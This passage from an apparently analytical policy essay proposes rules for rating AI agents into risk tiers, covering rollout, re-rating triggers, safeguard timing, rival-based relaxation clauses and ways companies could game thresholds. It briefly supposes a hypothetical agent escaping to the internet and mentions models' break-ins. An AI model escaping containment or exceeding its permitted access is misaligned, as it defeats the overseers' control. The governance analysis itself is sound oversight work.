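Assuming that every public open-weight agent rates 4 for reach would impose duties on thousands of hobby projects that never become popular. Steinberger himself called OpenClaw a hobby project and warned that "most non-techies should not install this". But waiting for evidence of popularity could impose the duties too late, since OpenClaw gained about 20,000 visible copies in under a week.

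A sensible compromise would be to ask only for precautions that take little effort at release. The agent could accept connections only from the user's own computer by default, require a strong password and run untrusted code in a sandbox. Sources disagree on whether OpenClaw met the first condition. Censys says it listened only locally by default, while Techzine says it was open to the internet. A later version added a sandbox, but ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register, says it was off by default.

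Once an open agent becomes popular, other companies can provide some of the safeguards. ClawHub could remove malicious skills even though it didn't control the agents that had installed them. Cloud companies could warn customers who were running unsafe versions. Techzine reports that 45% of the copies SecurityScorecard found were on Alibaba Cloud, so Alibaba could have contacted the owners of almost half of them. Censys put the share at 30% or more and cautioned that its scans might detect some hosts better than others.

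These measures would help, but they are much weaker than B's safeguards. For an open-weight agent, the design can't rely on any reach safeguard that has to work after release. That makes the capability test before publication more important, because the developer can't take the weights back.

### Few users, many people exposed

Agent C has the opposite problem. Its 60 users are easy to count, but that count is almost useless for estimating how many people it could harm. If each of its 12 electricity companies supplies a million homes, 12 million households depend on equipment that C adjusts, and most of them have probably never heard of it.

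Whether failures are separate or shared matters here too. Suppose C has a 1 in 12,000 chance each year of causing a blackout at any one company.

| | Separate failures | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any blackout in a year | About 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 12,000 |
| Homes that lose power | Usually 1 million | 12 million |
| Average number of homes losing power a year | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The company could borrow repair crews and perhaps power from its neighbours after a separate failure, but in a shared failure the neighbours that use C would lose power too.

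The design doesn't yet prevent C's developer from updating all 12 companies on the same night, because it requires gradual rollout only from a reach rating of 3, and C rates 1. Agents that rate 4 for both authority and criticality should also have to roll out updates gradually, one customer at a time. Starting with 1% of users, as B does, would be meaningless for an agent with 60 users, since 1% is less than one person.

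If C's developer waited two weeks between companies, an update would take 22 weeks to reach all 12. That is reasonable for a new feature but much too slow for a security fix, as OpenClaw's outdated copies suggest. The developer could test an urgent fix on a simulated network and then install it at all 12 companies over two days, with engineers ready to take over the equipment at each company.

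## Changing an agent's tier and deciding who assigns it

A rating describes an agent as it was when tested. Agent B's developer could replace its model overnight, and a customer could connect Agent A to a power station in an afternoon. The design therefore needs rules for when to rate an agent again, when to relax its safeguards and who decides.

Caputo and colleagues recommend classifying a system repeatedly over its life. The developer would forecast its tier before training, check the forecast during training, and test the finished model before and after adding safeguards. The early forecast matters because protection against theft has to be ready when training begins. After release, the developer would reassess the system if its abilities or the threats around it changed substantially.

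### Events that reopen a rating

| Event | Rating most likely to change | Example | When to rate again |
|---|---|---|---|
| New underlying model | Capability | B gets a much stronger model | Before anyone outside the company can use it |
| New permission | Authority | B's limit per purchase rises from $50 to $5,000 | Before the permission takes effect |
| Connection to a critical system | Criticality | A customer connects A to a power station's controls | Before the connection |
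| Fast growth | Reach | An app's users double every two months | When a forecast shows that safeguards could be late |
| Incident | Any | D reaches the internet | Immediately, with stricter safeguards in the meantime |

An agent's rating can change without changing its tier. B would stay in Tier 3 with the higher purchase limit, and A would stay in Tier 4 after the connection, but both would need extra safeguards.

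Incidents at other companies should count too, if the agent might have the same weakness. Anthropic found its own models' break-ins only because the attack on Hugging Face prompted it to look. Caputo and colleagues add that a new jailbreak or a newly skilled attacker can make an unchanged system more dangerous. Better surrounding software can make many old models more dangerous at once. They suggest grouping similar models and testing one from each group, although nobody has established that similar models gain equally from the same software.

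Repeating every test after every event would be wasteful, because a short check can establish which ratings might have changed. A new spending limit, for example, is no reason to repeat a month of cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reports that in October 2024 the company moved from comprehensive assessments every three months to every six, or sooner if a model's effective computing power had grown fourfold, because the shorter interval had led teams to test frequently rather than well.

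Some changes happen gradually, without any single event to mark them. For example, people may come to depend on B for their medical appointments over several years. A scheduled check of all four ratings, perhaps once a year, would catch this.

### Starting before the threshold

Suppose an agent's users double every two months, and a safeguard required above 10 million users takes six months to build. The number of users will double three times during those six months, which is an eightfold increase. Work must therefore start at one-eighth of the threshold, or 1.25 million users. In general:

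starting point = threshold ÷ 2^(building time ÷ doubling time).

| Users double every | Safeguard takes 3 months | Safeguard takes 6 months | Safeguard takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 1.25 million | 156,000 | 2,400 |
| 2 months | 3.5 million | 1.25 million | 156,000 |
| 6 months | 7.1 million | 5 million | 2.5 million |

If the developer in the example waited until it had 5 million users, it would cross the threshold two months later. By the time the safeguard was ready, it would have 40 million.

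The formula assumes steady growth, which is rare. If users began doubling every month just after work started, the agent would pass 10 million users with the safeguard half built. A developer that hosts its agent can prevent this by closing sign-ups at 10 million until the safeguard works. If growth slows, which is more common, the developer will have paid early for something it may not need. It can limit the waste by spending the first months on design and leaving the expensive parts until later.

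An agent that spreads as fast as OpenClaw did must have its safeguards in place at launch, because there would not be enough time to build them if work began at any realistic point afterward.

The same reasoning applies to capability. OpenAI says it will start work on safeguards when a system appears likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal decision. In cybersecurity, OpenAI rated Astra Critical about seven months after it first treated a model as High. A Critical safeguard that took nine months to build would have been late unless work on it had begun before OpenAI treated any model as High.

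### When to relax safeguards

If an agent entered and left a tier at the same number of users, small changes in that number could switch its safeguards on and off. With a threshold of 10 million, an agent with 10.1 million users in March, 9.9 million in April and 10.2 million in May would gain, lose and regain the same requirements. Counting errors alone could cause this. The threshold for leaving should therefore be lower. For example, an agent might leave the tier only after six months in a row below 8 million users.

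Caputo and colleagues make a related argument for "safety buffers", margins that keep measurement error from putting a borderline system in too low a tier. They want larger buffers in higher tiers, and stronger proof before anyone shrinks them.

The right gap also depends on how long a safeguard takes to rebuild. An agent that dropped to 8 million users and then resumed doubling every two months would be back at 10 million in about 20 days. At 8 million, its developer could stop rehearsing a return to the previous version, but until users fall below 1.25 million, it should keep any system that takes six months to build.

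For the other ratings, the best evidence is that the operator has removed the source of the danger, for example by revoking a credential, disconnecting the agent from a power station or replacing the model with a weaker one. An inspector can check all of these.

A clean record is weaker evidence. If nothing goes wrong in *n* independent actions, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Agent B has 100 million sessions a day, so a day without serious errors would suggest a rate below 3 in 100 million. If Agent C makes 10,000 changes a year, a clean year would still be consistent with three failures a year. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, so it gives almost no information about a hidden flaw that all copies share.

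The safeguard may also be the reason for the clean record. If engineers rejected 40 of C's 10,000 proposed changes, removing their approval would have let 40 bad changes through. The operator should therefore count how often a safeguard blocked a change. If the engineers rejected nothing, the operator could plant some faulty proposals to check whether the engineers were reading what they approved. The lack of other rejections would be good evidence about C only if the engineers caught the planted proposals.

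Operators should relax one safeguard at a time, and monitoring should go last because it supplies the evidence for every other decision.

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the early training of its next model by six weeks, to January. The company will then assess its safety work and extend the delay if it isn't satisfied, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* (in French). This is roughly the right way to structure a pause, because tying its end to progress is much better than tying it to a date, although Anthropic will be judging its own progress.

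### When a rival has weaker safeguards

A developer might also want to relax its safeguards because a competitor doesn't have any. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows this if the company can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then lower its own requirements for that field, but only if it:

- judges that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
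- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it (Fortune, 2025). Its logic holds if everyone who wants to attack a hospital can already use the rival's model, because OpenAI's refusals then prevent very little. But some attackers may only have access to OpenAI's model, or may find it easier to use. Suppose the rival's model creates a 2% chance of a serious attack each year, and weaker safeguards at OpenAI would raise it to 3%. The total risk would rise by half, so the first condition should rule the change out. In practice, nobody can measure these chances well.

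The third condition prevents OpenAI from matching the least careful company, but allows it to come close. If several developers had the same clause, each could be only slightly more careful than the least careful one.

A rival's behaviour is relevant mainly to misuse. If another company releases an unsafe agent, it is still just as harmful for Agent D to escape or for Agent B to make a million wrong purchases. A similar clause in this design should therefore apply only to refusals and other protections against malicious users, while isolation, monitoring and gradual rollout should stay in place.

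Anthropic changed its policy before any such case arose. Its original 2023 policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says the commitment covered both development and deployment.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that general commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on every developer. If a careful company paused alone, it says, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened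 competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Two commitments to delay remain, both for models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
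| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | Delay as needed until its own measures are at least as good |

The table leaves out the case that seems most likely, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but does not promise to. If it relies heavily on a comparison with rivals to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must approve the risk report.

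The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such promises from AI companies as worthless. Many also expected Anthropic to do nothing that would interfere much with its business. Its actions in November count against that prediction. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic postponed training and paused the general release of new advanced models, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said had led to "costly delays".

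Anthropic was therefore still willing to slow down, but it would decide when and for how long. A trigger is supposed to remove that choice, so critics are right that the policy became weaker as a commitment. Anthropic is probably also right that one company can't solve the problem by pausing on its own.

Shared thresholds would help with both concerns. Hours after Amodei published legislative proposals on 30 November, OpenAI proposed that all developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* explains that common standards would stop careful developers from falling behind. According to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits. It would rely partly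 on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published.

### Who knows enough to assign a tier

No single organisation is well placed to supply all four ratings for every agent. The developer knows most about the agent's capability. The deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work, knows what permissions it has granted. The operator of a critical system knows what would happen if that system failed. Whoever hosts the agent can usually count its users and copies.

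For Agent C, the developer would rate capability, and each of the 12 electricity companies would rate authority and criticality for its own equipment. Their ratings might differ. If 11 companies had an engineer approve every change and one didn't, only that company should have to meet the authority requirements for a rating of 4. It makes sense to rate capability once for the agent, and authority and criticality separately for each deployment.

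Agent D has the opposite problem. One company develops it, deploys it and runs the systems it touches. That company has all the information but also an interest in every rating being low.

Whoever supplies a rating should sign it and keep the evidence for it. A missing rating should default to 4. Toh and Jain's proposal to raise unproven systems by one tier is a milder version of this rule.

The formula computes the tier from the ratings, so most disputes will be about the ratings. Toh and Jain compare three ways of deciding who has the final say.

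| Who assigns the tier | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, under its own published framework | Fast | No independent check |
| Lawmakers or regulators, through thresholds in law | Authority over every company | Slow and coarse |
| An independent body, using published tests | Can verify a developer's claims | Needs access, expertise and independence |

Developers mostly assign their own ratings today. OpenAI's leaders can reject the internal advisory group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. People inside the company have several chances to object, but outsiders have no veto and can't easily see whether the internal checks still work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team remains.

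A company that sets its own thresholds can also change them. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July. The threshold now would not be met if overall progress stayed constant or slowed, even if AI made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic published its reasoning, which is plausible because other factors might keep offsetting the gain. But the wording could soon matter a great deal, and Anthropic wrote it while standing to benefit from a narrower definition.

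Legal thresholds avoid this and apply to careless companies too. They can also change what companies disclose. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's AI law and the EU Code of Practice. But a legislature can't keep rewriting the definition of a dangerous cyber capability as tests go out of date. Legal thresholds work better for things that people can count, such as users, copies or training computation.

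Toh and Jain favour having an independent body assign tiers. National AI safety institutes would do this in their own countries, and an international organisation would publish common criteria. Caputo and colleagues agree that companies have the most technical expertise but may cut corners under competitive pressure. However, they warn that auditors and regulators can also become too close to the industry. They think the public and governments should decide how much risk is acceptable, whoever does the testing.

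Finding suitable reviewers may be difficult. Anthropic's policy requires that outside reviewers have no financial interest in the company and don't depend entirely on business from it or similar companies. Anthropic also acknowledges that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of review. It must commission a full review if a report covers a model above the AI research threshold and leaves out so much that outsiders can't assess the report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also require an outside review of all or part of a report, though that review may stay private.

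It seems best to divide the work among lawmakers, developers and an independent body. The law would set the counting rules and require companies to supply ratings. Developers would assign Tiers 1 and 2, subject to random checks. The independent body would confirm Tiers 3 and 4 and could move any agent to a higher tier. To avoid long delays, a developer's own rating for an agent already in use could take effect immediately, unless it lowered the tier, in which case it would need approval first.

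### How companies could game the design

A developer could lower a product's tier by splitting it up. B's developer, for example, could replace its assistant with 50 regional apps that have a million users each. Each app would rate 2 for reach, and the tier would drop from 3 to 2, although one faulty update could still affect all 50 million people. To prevent this, the reach rating should use the total number of users of all agents that share a model, an update system or an owner. A shared model alone should be enough, since a flaw in it could affect customers of several companies.

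C's developer could also split the agent's authority between two programs, one that only recommends settings and another that automatically applies whatever it receives. The developer could then claim that the first has no authority and that the second is too simple to count as an agent. An inspector should rate the two as a single agent unless a person reviews the recommendations before they are applied and has enough time to do so.

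A company can legitimately hold its user count just below a threshold. If it really stops at 9.9 million users, it has limited how many people a fault can reach. A company cheats if it lets 12 million people use its agent and then closes inactive accounts shortly before the count. Using the highest monthly figure from the past year would prevent this. Regulators could also look for an unusual number of agents just below the threshold and inspect those first.

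The number of copies is easier to manipulate. Agent D already runs as many copies as a reach rating of 1 allows, but its developer could double the work each copy does without changing the rating. Activity logs would show this, so an inspector should ask for them whenever an agent's count is within, say, 10% of a threshold.

Resellers can hide users from the developer, and sometimes from everyone else. If B's developer sold the agent through 20 companies with 2.5 million users each, its own records might show only 20 customers. Its contracts should require resellers to report how many users they have, and to pass the same duty on to anyone they sell to. The developer can use traffic as a rough check on these reports. B's users average two sessions a day, so a reseller that sends 5 million sessions a day would be expected to have about 2.5 million users, and should have to explain a report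 of 100,000.

For Agent A, the greater danger is a reseller that gives access to people nobody has vetted. Each end customer should have a separate credential that the developer can trace and cancel, and a reseller that doesn't agree to this should not get the version that refuses fewer requests. These controls don't work for open-weight copies, which people can run without a reseller and without reporting to anyone.

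These countermeasures need penalties large enough to deter cheating. If staying in a lower tier saves a company $10 million a year and inspectors catch one case in four, a $20 million fine would cost a cheating company only $5 million a year on average. The fine would have to exceed $40 million before cheating cost more than it saved.
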